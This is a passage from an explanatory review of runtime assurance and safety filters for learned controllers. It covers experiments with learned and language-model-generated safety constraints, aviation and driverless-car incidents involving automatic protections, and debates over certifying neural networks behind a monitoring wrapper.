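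A high docking rate can also hide dangerous behaviour and make RTA seem hardly necessary. With a different RTA design, which has a speed boundary fixed in advance, agents trained without a penalty still docked in 83 per cent of the tests after the researchers switched RTA off. However, they exceeded the speed limit in 155 of 230 steps on average.

RTA can also ruin a good controller's performance. In three-dimensional tests, agents trained with the speeding penalty docked 80 per cent of the time without RTA, but only 3 per cent of the time with one of the safety filters, which intervened at every step. Agents trained under that filter in three different ways got identical average rewards and flight times, so the filter was evidently controlling the spacecraft regardless of their commands. Such a filter may satisfy its safety proof, but completing the mission then depends on the filter rather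 than the agent.

More recent work has found benefits from training with RTA. *Learning When to Act* (2026) describes agents that choose both a command and how long to wait before the next one, because less frequent updates reduce communication. Without RTA, the average interval between updates fell from 0.385 to 0.266 seconds for a pendulum and from 0.281 to 0.222 seconds for a four-rotor drone. The drone also strayed further from its target state. The experiment removed the penalty for interventions along with RTA, so it cannot show which of the two had helped. Hamilton and colleagues' results give some reason to think it was the penalty.

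### Constraints from a language model

Some requirements are easy to state in words but hard to write as a boundary in space. For example, a robot arm should not carry a cup of water over a laptop, even if it would not collide with anything. The same movement with a dry sponge is harmless. An engineer could write a constraint for this case, but a household contains too many combinations of objects to cover by hand.

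Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, generate such constraints with a large language model. Their semantic safety filter works as follows:

1. Software combines 50 to 200 camera and depth images into a three-dimensional map of the scene. It separates the objects and labels each one from a list of categories.
2. For each object, the software asks the language model, GPT-4o, whether the item in the robot's grip would be unsafe above it, under it, around it or in one of nine other spatial relations. It asks several times and takes the majority answer. It also asks whether the robot should approach the object cautiously and whether it may rotate the item.
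3. If the answer is that water above the laptop is unsafe, the software extends the laptop's outline upwards beyond the robot's reach and fits a smooth shape around the result.
4. The shape supplies the function h for an ordinary barrier-function filter, which keeps the arm out of the forbidden region. Where the language model advises caution, the filter uses a smaller α, so the arm approaches the boundary more slowly.

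The researchers tested the filter on a real robot arm steered by a person. They used eight combinations of scene and held object, with five movements each. When the arm carried a cup of water near a laptop and some books, it violated at least one constraint in 59 per cent of time steps without a filter, and in 42 per cent with a filter that only prevented collisions. With the semantic filter, the arm violated no constraints in any of the eight combinations. In further tests, learned policies moved objects in a kitchen, and the filter stopped the robot from putting a metal cup in a microwave and a pressurised spray can on a stove.

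The researchers counted only violations of the constraints that the language model had produced, so the count of zero measures how well the system enforced those constraints. If no constraint had covered a dangerous movement, the robot could have made it without adding to the count.

To check the constraints themselves, Brunke and colleagues compared the model's answers with a list of more than 50 constraints that they considered correct. When they asked about one relation at a time, the model found 99 per cent of the constraints on the list, but only 60 per cent of the constraints it proposed were on the list, so about two in five were unnecessary. When they asked for all the constraints at once, the model found 78 per cent of the list, and only 29 per cent of its proposals were correct.

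Unnecessary constraints restrict the robot's movement, while a missing one leaves a hazard outside the envelope. If the 99 per cent figure held in a home with 500 relevant constraints, about five would be missing. The true figure could be worse, because the researchers reworded their questions until the model reached the accuracy they wanted on a validation dataset.

The language model's answers also depend on the vision software's labels. If the software labels a closed laptop as a book, the language model answers a question about a book. The experiments used scenes in which nothing moved except the robot and what it held, so they do not show what happens when someone puts down a laptop after the robot has made its map.

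The filter does not strictly enforce the constraint on rotation. It penalizes rotation instead, because a strict limit could leave it with no permitted command. The arm's median rotation speed was 75 per cent lower with a cup of water than with a sponge, but no theorem guarantees that the arm won't tip the cup.

### Constraints learned from images

Even with a language model, someone has to turn "above the laptop" into a shape, and some failures have no obvious shape. A robot that lifts an open bag of sweets from the wrong end may spill them, depending on the bag's stiffness, its contents and the speed of the movement. The robot's cameras cannot see where all the sweets are.

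*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) builds a safety filter for such cases from a world model, a set of neural networks that learns from recordings how actions change what the robot observes. One network, the encoder, compresses each observation into a list of numbers called a latent. Another predicts the next latent from the current one and an action.

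People label images in which a failure has happened, such as sweets on the table. A classifier learns from these labels to give each latent z a score ℓ(z), which is positive for a safe scene and negative for a failure. The software then trains a further network to approximate a value V:

V(z) = the smaller of ℓ(z) and the best V(z′) that any action can reach

Here z′ is the predicted next latent, and V is the worst future score if the robot does everything it can to avoid failure. The scenes with positive ℓ form a learned version of the constraint set, and those with positive V form a learned version of the recoverable set. In one simulation, a robot knocked two blocks, which began to topple in step 14. V became negative in that step, but ℓ became negative only in step 28, when the blocks had fallen over.

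During operation, the filter predicts the latent that the primary controller's command would produce and passes the command if V is above a small positive threshold. Otherwise, a learned safety policy chooses actions that keep V high. The constraint, the plant model, the monitor and the backup are all neural networks in this design.

The researchers began with a simulated car for which they could calculate the correct recoverable set. They started it from 250 states from which an ideal controller could avoid the obstacle. The image-based safety policy succeeded from 240 of them, and a learned policy with access to the car's exact position succeeded from 246.

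Their robot experiments gave higher failure rates:

| Task | Failures without the filter | Failures with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Lifting a block from between two others, simulated | 18 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
| Lifting a bag of sweets, policy trained on unsafe examples | 11 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| Lifting a bag of sweets, policy trained on safe examples | 1 of 15 | 1 of 15 |

In the simulated task, the filter prevented almost half of the failures, and the robot still lifted the block in every run that did not fail. A competing learned filter reduced failures to 11 of 50 at its stricter setting but left the task unfinished in 35 runs. With the real robot, three of the four remaining spills involved a single sweet, whereas the unfiltered policy often emptied most of the bag. With only fifteen runs, however, the results are compatible with a true failure rate between about 8 and 55 per cent.

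The filter worked with bags of a different colour from those in its training data, and on a black tablecloth. With stiffer bags of another brand, it failed to prevent spills from two of the three kinds. In one case it started to intervene before the spill, but too late. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that the encoder recognised the new bags as similar to the old ones, but the prediction network had never learned how the new bags move.

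The researchers acknowledge that the filter can only prevent outcomes that the world model can predict, so the training data must include failures. Their robot data contained 150 deliberate spills of sweets, but comparable failures involving people or aircraft would not be as easy to produce. They also state that their implementation has no formal assurance, because the world model, the classifier and the value network can each be wrong.

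### The evidence that a learned envelope needs

An engineer can read a handwritten constraint and argue about whether it is correct, but a learned envelope has to be tested. Its errors can be hard to notice because they change what the monitor classifies as dangerous.

A world model can make a dangerous plan look safe. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) gives an example in which the robot enters a situation missing from the training data. The model then predicts that the robot jumps out of the danger zone into a safe position, which is physically impossible, so the filter does not intervene. The paper proposes treating unfamiliar latents as unsafe. *When World Models Lie* (2026) describes a filter that continually compares the model's predictions with what the robot observes. When the errors grow, the filter considers a wider range of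 possible latents and acts on the worst of them.

Neither method can restore information that the encoder has discarded. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) demonstrated this in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* with a ball in a simulated maze. Sensors gave the ball's position and speed, but a block in its way appeared only in the camera image, and the world model's encoder almost completely dropped the block. Two scenes that differed only in the block's position therefore had practically the same latent, although an action could be safe in one and cause a collision in the other. A filter that relies on this latent must treat both scenes alike. Comparing predictions with observations does not help before the collision, because both leave out the block.

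The researchers compared three sources for the filter's latent and used *conformal calibration* to give each filter the same statistical guarantee. They computed each filter's danger scores for 598 hazardous actions held out of the training data, then set the filter to refuse any action that scored at least as high as the eleventh-lowest of these scores. A new hazardous action drawn from the same source as these 598 then has at most a 2 per cent chance of passing.

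| Source of the latent | Hazards accepted | Hazards caused by the block accepted | Safe actions refused | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 1.8% | 15.3% | 30% | 39% |
| World model trained on safety labels as well | 2.1% | 11.6% | 32% | 32% |
| Separate encoder trained only on safety labels | 2.1% | 2.9% | 16% | 72% |

All three filters accepted close to the promised 2 per cent of hazards overall, but the one on the ordinary world model accepted 15 per cent of those caused by the block. Its overall rate stayed low because most hazards in the data involved the walls, which it handled well. It also refused many safe actions, and the share of goals reached fell from 72 per cent without a filter to 39 per cent. Using a separate encoder avoided most of this drop, although slightly more runs ended against a wall. These results come from one maze and one world model.

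The separate encoder also removes a dependence between the planner and the filter. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026), a survey of the field, warns that shared representations and data can make several components fail together. If the planner and the filter read the same latent and the block is missing from it, the planner steers into the block and the filter allows it. The survey also cautions that accurate predictions alone do not establish safety. A model can predict almost every pixel correctly and still omit the block.

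Even a correctly calibrated filter gives a much weaker guarantee than the induction proof, because the 2 per cent chance of passing a hazardous action applies to each one. If a planner proposes ten hazardous actions during a journey and the filter's errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 18 per cent.

The calibration also depends on where the actions come from. Mootz and colleagues calibrated their filters on random actions and left actions proposed by a planner for future work. A planner might favour the hazards that the filter scores as safe, and a retrained planner might favour different ones. A team would therefore need new evidence each time it replaced the primary controller, a need that ordinary RTA is meant to remove.

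## What accident and incident reports show about automatic protections

Before a monitor can protect against a hazard, engineers have to express it as a number a computer can check. They list the hazards, write a constraint for each one, choose a variable that sensors can measure, set a threshold, and decide what the backup will do when the variable crosses that threshold. Protection can be lost at any of these steps, and accident reports often contain enough detail to identify which step it was.

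### From a hazard to an enforced boundary

Airbus airliners have an automatic protection against stalling. A wing stalls when its angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the oncoming air, becomes too large. The wing then loses much of its lift.

| Step | Stall protection on an Airbus | How protection can be lost |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The aircraft stalls and falls | Nobody puts the hazard on the list |
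| Written constraint | The angle of attack stays below the stalling angle | The constraint covers only part of the hazard |
| Measured variable | The angle of attack, from three sensors on the fuselage | The reading no longer matches the real angle |
| Threshold | A preset angle at which the computers act | The backup acts too late, or interrupts normal flight |
| Backup action | The computers lower the nose | The action is too weak, or is itself dangerous |

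Brat and Pai cover these steps in their recommendations for aircraft. They want designers to derive what the monitor checks from a safety analysis and from requirements that domain experts have validated. The monitored variables must be observable, and the backup must be safe from every state in which the monitor might activate it. Designers must also confirm that actual operating conditions match their assumptions.

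They also recommend that engineers treat the RTA system as a possible source of hazards. A computer that can lower an aircraft's nose to prevent a stall can also lower it when there is no stall. Engineers therefore have to repeat the safety analysis with the monitor and the backup included.

The systems below have the structure of RTA, although their makers mostly use other names. Brat and Pai do count the F-16's ground-avoidance system as RTA. In that system and in the Airbus protections, the primary controller is usually a human pilot, so these cases provide evidence about monitors, backups and envelopes but little about learned controllers. The two cases involving driverless cars are closer to current work on learned components, but their fallbacks are less like a textbook backup controller because they handle the aftermath of a crash or a situation the software cannot clearly interpret.

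### The F-16's ground collision record

The US Air Force began equipping its F-16 fighters with Auto GCAS in 2014. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, a page from the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), reports that the system has since saved 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. An earlier AFRL article reported 10 aircraft and 11 pilots. *Auto GCAS*, a page from the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, reports 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. The two higher counts are undated, so Lockheed Martin's may simply be more recent. *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’*, a press report in EurAsian Times, also credits the technology with saving three F-22s.

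Calling an event a "save" means judging what would have happened without the system. That judgement is easy for the trainee in Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, who lost consciousness under high acceleration and was unable to fly the aircraft when Auto GCAS pulled it up. It is a little less certain for the F-22 pilot in the *EurAsian Times* report, who became disoriented over Alaska in 2020 and lost control, because a disoriented pilot might still recover in time.

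Auto GCAS suits runtime assurance unusually well because the ground does not move, engineers can store its shape in a map, and an aircraft that is about to hit it almost always needs to pull up. The boundary that triggers a recovery can therefore closely match the real hazard.

Auto GCAS does not protect against everything that kills F-16 pilots. AFRL attributes 75 per cent of F-16 fatalities to controlled flight into terrain, in which a working aircraft hits the ground, and estimates that the system can prevent 98 per cent of these. If both figures are right, it could prevent about 74 per cent of all F-16 fatalities. The remaining quarter includes hazards that its envelope does not cover.

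Collisions with other aircraft are one such hazard. According to Air Combat Command, which runs the Air Force's fighter fleet, a separate system called Auto ACAS prevents them, and the Air Force has been working to combine the two systems. Combining them is harder than adding a second constraint, because a pull-up that avoids a hillside could put the aircraft in the path of another.

The record also cannot confirm the figure of 98 per cent, which would require a count of the equipped F-16s that hit the ground anyway. Even if none had, 11 successes in 11 emergencies would be compatible with a true success rate of about 76 per cent. The saves are strong evidence that the system works in real emergencies, but they are too few to show how often it would fail.

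### Qantas 72: a protection that acted on false data

On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet (about 11,300 metres) from Singapore to Perth when its nose suddenly dropped. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau found in its final report, *In-flight upset* (2011), that the flight computers had lowered the nose to protect the aircraft from a stall that was not happening. Almost everyone who was not strapped in hit the ceiling, and at least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured, 12 of them seriously.

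The A330 has three units that supply the computers with airspeed, angle of attack and other data. Two minutes before the accident, one of the units began to send false values in short bursts, or spikes, and labelled the false air data as valid. The other two units worked normally. The computers had the following rules for dealing with a disagreement about the angle of attack:

1. Normally, they used the average of the first two sensors, and compared all three to check for errors.
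2. If the first or second sensor departed sharply from the other two, they ignored the new readings and kept the last good value for 1.2 seconds.
3. After 1.2 seconds, they accepted the next readings as valid.

The flaw was in the third rule, which let the computers use a second spike if it was present when the 1.2 seconds ran out. Another safeguard excluded a unit for the rest of the flight if its reading stayed wrong for more than a second, but these spikes were too short to trigger it.

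Airbus reproduced the accident in simulation. The real angle of attack was about 2.3 degrees and the spike was 50.6 degrees, so the computers calculated an average of about 26 degrees. In response, they moved the elevators, the control surfaces on the tail that raise or lower the nose, by 10 degrees. The stall protection supplied 4 degrees, and the other 6 came from a mechanism that counters the aircraft's tendency to pitch up at high speed and a high angle of attack. For about 1.8 seconds, the pilots' controls had no effect on the aircraft's pitch. A second, weaker pitch-down followed almost three minutes later.

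If the computers had used the middle value of the three sensors instead of an average, they would have ignored the spike. Airbus did use the middle value for most other measurements. It made an exception for the angle of attack because the positions of the sensors on the fuselage caused aerodynamic problems. Airbus had designed the flawed rules to correct a problem that flight tests exposed in an earlier version.

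#### Why the safety analysis missed the flaw

Airbus's safety analysis had included the danger that false angle-of-attack data could make the computers lower the nose, but not the particular way it happened here. The ATSB examined several reasons for the omission.

One method of analysis starts from the known failures of each component and works out their consequences. The data unit's manufacturer had not listed repeated spikes as a possible failure, and neither it nor Airbus had seen them before, so the analysts had no reason to work out what such spikes would cause.

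Engineers can also start from the dangerous outcome and search for anything in the design that could produce it. The ATSB thought a systematic check of how the rules handled every type of input, especially when switching from one rule to the next, would probably have exposed the flaw. It could not establish how much of this checking Airbus had done, because the work was almost twenty years old.

Testing did not help either, because engineers mostly test for the problems they have thought of. A stricter written requirement that the design cope with any fault in a single unit might not have led to more tests, because Airbus already assumed that it could.

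The failure was therefore in the measured variable. Software between the sensors and the threshold selected which readings to use, and its behaviour mattered as much as the threshold. The input manager in ASTM's architecture has the same job.

#### The harm came from the backup action

The aircraft never violated the written constraint. Its angle of attack stayed well below the stalling angle, and lowering the nose reduced it further. The passengers were hurt because the aircraft accelerated downwards faster than they did, which a constraint on the angle of attack does not rule out.

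The induction proof has the same gap, because a false alarm can do more than reduce performance unless the constraints also cover the harm that the backup can do.

Airbus had limited that harm in other ways. Within 500 feet (about 150 metres) of the ground, the stall protection acted only if the angle of attack stayed high for two seconds. The computers rejected any unit whose reading was wrong for more than one second, so such spikes could not trigger the protection at that height. The second mechanism worked only at high speed. In simulations just above 500 feet, the aircraft lost less than 100 feet of height after a false pitch-down. The ATSB therefore thought it very unlikely that the flaw could have destroyed an aircraft.

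The system also switched off the stall protection if the calculated angle exceeded 30 degrees. A larger spike could therefore have caused a smaller pitch-down, because only the second mechanism would have been active.

These limits conflict with the RTA design aim of a large recoverable set. A more powerful backup enlarges that set, but it also does more damage when the monitor triggers it by mistake. Designers who consider only the recoverable set will tend to make the backup too powerful.

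### XL Airways 888T: two frozen sensors

While developing the A330, Airbus considered the possibility that two angle-of-attack sensors could fail in the same way at the same time, which would cause the computers to reject the one correct reading. According to the ATSB, Airbus judged this extremely improbable.

Seven weeks after the Qantas accident, there was another accident involving a different Airbus model. An A320 operated by XL Airways Germany crashed into the sea near Perpignan, France, on 27 November 2008, killing all seven people on board. David and Sartorius, who both worked at the French accident bureau, the BEA, describe its investigation in *Hands across the sea* (2011).

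Three days before the flight, workers had rinsed dust off the aircraft without covering the sensors, although the cleaning procedure required it. Water got into two of the three sensors and froze during the cruise. Both stuck at about 4 degrees, a normal angle for cruising. Because their readings matched, the aircraft's fault detection did not warn the crew.

A calculation that treats the sensors as independent underestimates the chance of this kind of event. Suppose each sensor has a 1 in 100,000 chance of freezing on a given flight. If the failures were independent, two particular sensors would freeze together on 1 flight in 10 billion. But one careless rinse can wet both sensors, and the same cold air then freezes them, so the true chance may be thousands of times higher.

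#### How the protection was lost

The aircraft was on a check flight before its return to its owner, Air New Zealand. In one of the planned checks, the pilots would demonstrate the stall protection by slowing the aircraft until the computers intervened.

The Airbus manual for such checks specified about 14,000 feet (4,300 metres) for this one. But the crew had not arranged airspace for test manoeuvres, and a controller refused their requests. They improvised, and eventually slowed the aircraft at about 3,000 feet (900 metres) while approaching the airport.

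As the aircraft slowed, its real angle of attack rose, but the two frozen sensors still showed about 4 degrees and the protection did not act. The cockpit display gave no warning because the computers used the same sensors to calculate the minimum speeds it showed, so those limits fell along with the aircraft's speed.

According to the official findings, which Albright reproduces in a case study, the correct minimum speed was 107 knots. The crew's written programme listed the minimum speeds, but nobody read them out. The aircraft slowed through 107 knots, and seven seconds later, at 99 knots, a stall warning sounded. It came from the third sensor, which was still working.

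The captain added power and pushed the nose down, as pilots learn to do. But as the aircraft slowed, the automatic trim had gradually moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to its full nose-up position, which made recovery harder. According to the Flight Safety Foundation's summary of the official report, working stall protection would have stopped the trim from doing this.

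The aircraft then began to roll and pitch violently, and its air data sources disagreed so much that the computers treated all of them as failed. The computers switched to a simpler mode called direct law, in which the pilots have to adjust the trim by hand. A message to do so appeared, but none of the pilots reacted. With full power and the stabiliser still at its limit, the nose rose to 57 degrees. The aircraft hit the sea 62 seconds after the first stall warning.

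The switch to direct law was also a reasonable fallback, since computers should not fly an aircraft using data that may be wrong. But it left the stabiliser in a dangerous position and gave the pilots an extra task during an emergency. The BEA recommended studying how to better warn crews of such changes.

The official report, as reproduced by the Aviation Safety Network, gives the probable cause as a combination of the frozen sensors, the improvised demonstration and the crew's failure to stop it at the listed speeds. The contributing factors include the low height, the workload and the lack of rules for flights of this kind. An ordinary flight with the same frozen sensors would probably have ended safely, because airline pilots do not normally fly slowly enough to trigger the protection.

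This crew did so because they expected the protection to catch the aircraft. Hamilton and colleagues found a similar reliance in some agents they trained with RTA on. The monitor can therefore affect how often the plant comes near the boundary, and its failures matter more when the primary controller relies on it.

The aircraft's computers estimated its weight in two ways, from the angle of attack and from the take-off weight minus the fuel burned. The frozen sensors made the two estimates differ. The computers displayed a message to check the weight, but the crew did not notice it. A monitor could use a similar comparison to detect matching errors that a vote among identical sensors would miss.

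#### The same fault in the opposite direction

Frozen sensors can also trigger the protection when it is not needed. Pen Test Partners, a security company, describes a flight on which an Airbus A321 began to descend without a command from its pilots. Technicians on the ground suspected that two of its three sensors had frozen and were giving too high an angle. The crew had already switched off the third data unit, which made no difference. The technicians suggested switching off the other two, but warned that this would put the aircraft into a mode with fewer protections. The aircraft landed safely, and the authorities issued emergency instructions for pilots.

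In many machines, engineers can arrange for a sensor fault to cause only a harmless false alarm. A lift that loses its door signal, for example, can stay where it is. An error in an aircraft's angle-of-attack reading can be dangerous in either direction, because a reading that is too low removes the stall protection and one that is too high can push the aircraft towards the ground. Engineers therefore need better measurements or a limit on what the backup can do, since making the monitor more cautious does not solve the problem.

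### Cruise: pulling over with a person under the car

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, but ran over her and stopped with her underneath. It then pulled towards the side of the road, dragging her about 6 metres at up to about 12 km/h.

Cruise commissioned the engineering consultancy Exponent to examine the technical causes of the crash. In its report, published in January 2024, Exponent found that the car's software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact. Cruise explained in its recall notice to the American road safety regulator that this error led the software to pull the car over when it should have stayed where it was.

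Pulling over is often a sensible response to a collision, because a car that stays in a traffic lane may cause another one. The fallback worked as its designers intended and was dangerous only because the pedestrian was under the car. A backup has to be safe in that situation too, but the software had no way to represent it and so could not check for it. One of the car's side cameras showed the pedestrian's legs, but the software did not track them.

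The software misclassified the collision. The designers had also made the choice of fallback depend on the type of collision, without a reliable check that the car could move without hurting anyone. A better classifier would have prevented this accident, but a check for people close to the car would also cover collisions that the classifier gets wrong.

Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars and changed the software so that a car would remain stationary after a crash like this one.

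### Waymo: a cautious stop repeated across a city

Staying put can also cause harm. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco affected about 130,000 customers and disabled many traffic lights. Waymo driverless taxis stopped at junctions and in traffic lanes, adding to the congestion, and the company suspended its service.

Waymo said a few days later that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a junction where every driver has to stop and take turns, and that they sometimes ask a remote employee to confirm their plan before continuing. During the power cut, the company said, so many cars asked at once that employees could not answer them all promptly, and the cars waited in the road.

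Such a fallback works well until requests arrive faster than employees can answer them, and then it fails for almost everyone. Suppose that employees can answer 20 requests a minute. They have time to spare if 15 arrive each minute, but with 30 the backlog grows by 10 a minute. After an hour, 600 cars are waiting and a new request takes half an hour to reach the front.

The backup action failed because it depended on a shared resource. An engineer who examined a single car would find little wrong, since the car stops, requests help and soon moves on. The hazard appears only when one event affects the whole fleet, just as one rinse affected two sensors on the A320. The hazard also extends to people outside the system, because a car that stops in a junction blocks everyone behind it, possibly including an ambulance, whereas the robot that a safety filter holds at a wall only fails to reach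 its goal.

Waymo reported that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic lights that day, so most of them evidently coped with at least some junctions. Calculating a success rate would also require the number of times a car got stuck. The company planned to give its cars information about power cuts so they could proceed with fewer requests. This should reduce the congestion, but it would remove a human check from some crossings, so Waymo would need evidence that the cars judge those crossings well without it.

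### Why the reports rarely give a failure rate

Investigators can find hazards that nobody included in the envelope, because they start from the harm and work backwards. However, most accident reports cannot establish a failure rate on their own, because they do not give the number of hours or kilometres in which nothing happened.

In the Qantas investigation, ATSB knew of only one such accident in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the similar A340, a rate of about 3.6 in 100 million flight hours. The certification guidance allowed up to 10 in 100 million for a failure with "hazardous" effects, one level below "catastrophic", so ATSB concluded that the flaw had been within the acceptable range.

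A single accident is weak evidence for that conclusion. If such accidents occur at random, one in 28 million hours is compatible with a true rate between about 0.1 and 20 per 100 million hours, and the upper end is twice the permitted limit. The figure also covers only one flaw. Other flaws in the same protection would have their own rates, and the calculation leaves out any that had not yet caused an accident.

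Accident reports also over-represent the occasions when a fault did harm. The ATSB found two other flights on which a data unit had produced the same kind of spikes. One was on the same aircraft two years earlier, when false stall warnings occurred over a 30-minute period with no reported effect on the aircraft's flight path. Such events can reveal a weakness before anyone gets hurt, but they are easy to overlook because they seem to have had little effect.

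Cruise estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury similar to that of its crash might occur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. The range is wide because it comes from one crash and assumptions about how often similar ones would happen.

Judging whether a protection is worth having requires both an accurate rate of harmful interventions and a count of the accidents it prevented. The Auto GCAS record includes a count of accidents prevented but no matching count of failures. The Qantas report describes a failure and gives the flight hours, but has no count of stalls prevented. The two sources cannot be combined because they concern different systems and hazards.

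Operators could collect the missing figures by recording every intervention, whether or not anything went wrong, along with the hours of operation. Brat and Pai recommend that RTA systems store monitoring data for this kind of analysis. Someone would still have to judge which interventions were necessary and search the ordinary flight data for times when the monitor should have acted but didn't, since a log of interventions omits them.

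## Whether runtime assurance makes a learned component certifiable

An operator needs years of flying to collect a useful log of interventions, but an aviation authority has to judge an aircraft before it enters service. Hobbs and colleagues define this judgement, called *certification*, as determining whether a system meets the criteria or standards for systems of its kind. A neural network cannot meet many of the criteria for aircraft software, and some supporters of runtime assurance argue that it should not have to.

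### The case for approving an aircraft with an unassured network

ASTM's 2021 standard, F3269-21, presents runtime assurance as an alternative to design-time assurance for complex functions. It could let a manufacturer use a function without the records that developers normally produce under DO-178 and DO-254, aviation's standards for software and electronic hardware. ASTM's examples include car components with a long service history and industrial products whose source code is unavailable. The manufacturer could also keep improving the function during and after certification, with few changes to the approval.

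Under runtime assurance, the authority approves an aircraft that contains the network, relying on evidence about the parts around it, but does not certify the network itself. The monitor, the switch and the backup must meet whatever design assurance level the safety assessment assigns to them. In 2017, ASTM assumed that nobody would certify the complex function (here, the network) and concluded that it could not be the only means of keeping the flight safe. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021), in a version that marks changes from the 2017 edition, includes the original wording.

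Darren Cofer's slides for Collins Aerospace contain the best argument for this arrangement. Under DO-178C, the current software standard, developers have to show that a program does what its requirements describe and nothing else. They write tests from the requirements and measure which parts of the code the tests exercise, because unexercised code might do something nobody asked for. This check reveals little about a neural network, whose behaviour depends on its weights. The same few lines of arithmetic run for every input, so a single test can exercise nearly all of the code. Cofer proposes accepting that the network may behave in unintended ways and building the aircraft so that this cannot affect its safety. RTA would then rule out dangerous unintended behaviour for the aircraft as a whole, and developers would not have to rule it out for the network.

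According to the slides, the developers of the standard's 2017 edition also wanted the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to agree that a drone's maker could change the complex function, along with its avionics and sensors, without recertifying the vehicle. This was a goal rather than FAA policy. It also goes further than the safety proof allows, because new sensors could change the measurements that the monitor relies on.

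Hobbs and colleagues write that RTA removes the need to design the primary controller to traditional safety standards, and they describe it as a near-term path to certifying autonomous controllers. They still want some confidence in the primary controller. But the safety proof holds for any network, so supporters of the strong claim can fairly ask what further evidence about the network would add.

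### Why NASA's recommendations keep the obligations in place

Brat and Pai take the opposite position in their recommendations for NASA. They write that using RTA "does not replace or eliminate" the assurance obligations on the monitored function, and they call this a notable difference from ASTM's standard.

Their main reason is that a manufacturer must demonstrate the safety of the integrated system, and the network, the monitor and the backup may interact in ways that no analysis of the separate parts would reveal. For example, a network that constantly pushes an aircraft towards the edge of its envelope might cause rapid switching between controllers, even though each controller works well alone. Evidence about the network adds a second layer of protection against such interactions.

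Brat and Pai also cite the ASTM standard's advice that designers "should not use RTA as a substitute for poor complex function design". They argue that the usual assurance objectives provide the basis for deciding whether a design is poor. But ASTM standards use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, so a designer could comply with every requirement without following this advice.

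In the 2017 edition, ASTM also recommended that manufacturers design, test and validate the complex function so that it performs as intended. It noted that repeated use of the backup during a single mission may indicate that the function is not performing properly. ASTM therefore treated the number of interventions as evidence about the function's quality, even though this edition assumed no certification of the function.

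The two positions are closer than they seem. In the introduction to the 2021 edition, ASTM describes RTA as something to use instead of design-time assurance "or in combination with" it. Brat and Pai do not specify how much evidence about the network would be enough. If they required all the evidence a manufacturer would need without RTA, the monitor might make the aircraft safer but would not make the network easier to approve. Their recommendations are also preliminary and meant to inform regulators, who can reject them.

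### How a wrapper changes the design assurance level

Civil aviation rules already allow less evidence for one part of a system when another part protects against its errors. They use design assurance levels (DALs), which run from A, the strictest, to E.

Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023) explain in *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* that a safety-critical function has both a maximum failure rate and a DAL. The failure rate is measured per hour of operation, while the DAL sets a level of rigour in development that is meant to prevent design errors. A pump wears out at a rate that engineers can measure, but a software mistake is present from the first flight and causes a failure only when particular conditions trigger it.

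For conventional software, developers might assign level A to a simple monitor and level C to the complex function it checks. Fenn and colleagues examined whether the same allocation would work for a neural network with an RTA wrapper, meaning the monitor, switch and backup around it. If the wrapper needs level A, they conclude, current processes impose three conditions:

1. The network must meet at least level C.
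2. The monitor must correctly detect all of the network's failure conditions, under all operating conditions.
3. No failure of the network may cause the monitor to fail.

They think engineers may be able to meet the third condition by isolating the two components from each other, but are unsure whether anyone can meet the first two.

#### Reaching level C

Level C is much less demanding than level A, but it still requires evidence about the network, and in 2023 there was no agreed way to produce that evidence. Fenn and colleagues also found no broadly accepted technique for determining how often a machine-learning component fails. They mention that the European regulator and the company Daedalean claimed in a 2020 report to have determined such rates, but the public version left out the explanation of the method.

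Designers can also take credit for a protective architecture only once. Suppose they divide a level A landing function between two independent systems. They develop the first to level A, which lets them develop the second to level C. If the second system contains a neural network, they cannot then reduce the network to level E by adding an RTA wrapper inside that system. Without this rule, designers could repeat the reduction until a critical function depended on parts that nobody had examined closely.

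#### Detecting every failure condition

How hard the second condition is to meet depends on what the network does. If it steers the aircraft, the monitor can predict where each command would take the aircraft without diagnosing the fault inside the network. In aviation, a failure condition is defined by its effect on the aircraft and its occupants, so a monitor with a complete envelope could detect the dangerous ones. Meeting the second condition then depends on whether the envelope is complete.

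A monitor for a network that interprets camera images has to recognise when the network's answer is wrong. Fenn and colleagues point out that many programs for detecting unfamiliar inputs are themselves learned, so they have the same assurance problem the monitor was supposed to solve. Such programs also miss inputs that resemble the training data but still mislead the network.

Designers also have to decide where the complex function ends. Camera software usually adjusts and resizes an image before the network receives it. If the monitor uses the same processed image, the designers must develop this ordinary software to level A, like the monitor. If they treated it as part of the level C function, the monitor would depend on less rigorously developed software.

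#### A backup that brings no reduction

One design for a drone's collision-avoidance system, which Fenn and colleagues take from earlier work, shows that a conventional alternative controller is not enough to lower the assurance level required of a learned component. Neural networks give advice in most situations, and a conventional lookup table takes over where the networks are known to perform badly. The design is meant to save memory and power, since a table covering every situation would be much larger.

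The networks must meet the full assurance level of the collision-avoidance function, even though the arrangement resembles a primary controller with a backup. Each part handles its own share of the situations alone, so nothing catches the networks' errors in theirs. An RTA wrapper lowers the assurance level required of a network only because it can intervene wherever the network operates.

This analysis supports Brat and Pai's position, but the two documents are not independent, because Ganesh Pai co-wrote both. The analysis also describes existing rules, which regulators could change. It does not show that an aircraft with an unexamined network and a good wrapper would be dangerous.

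### An argument written for the US military's criteria

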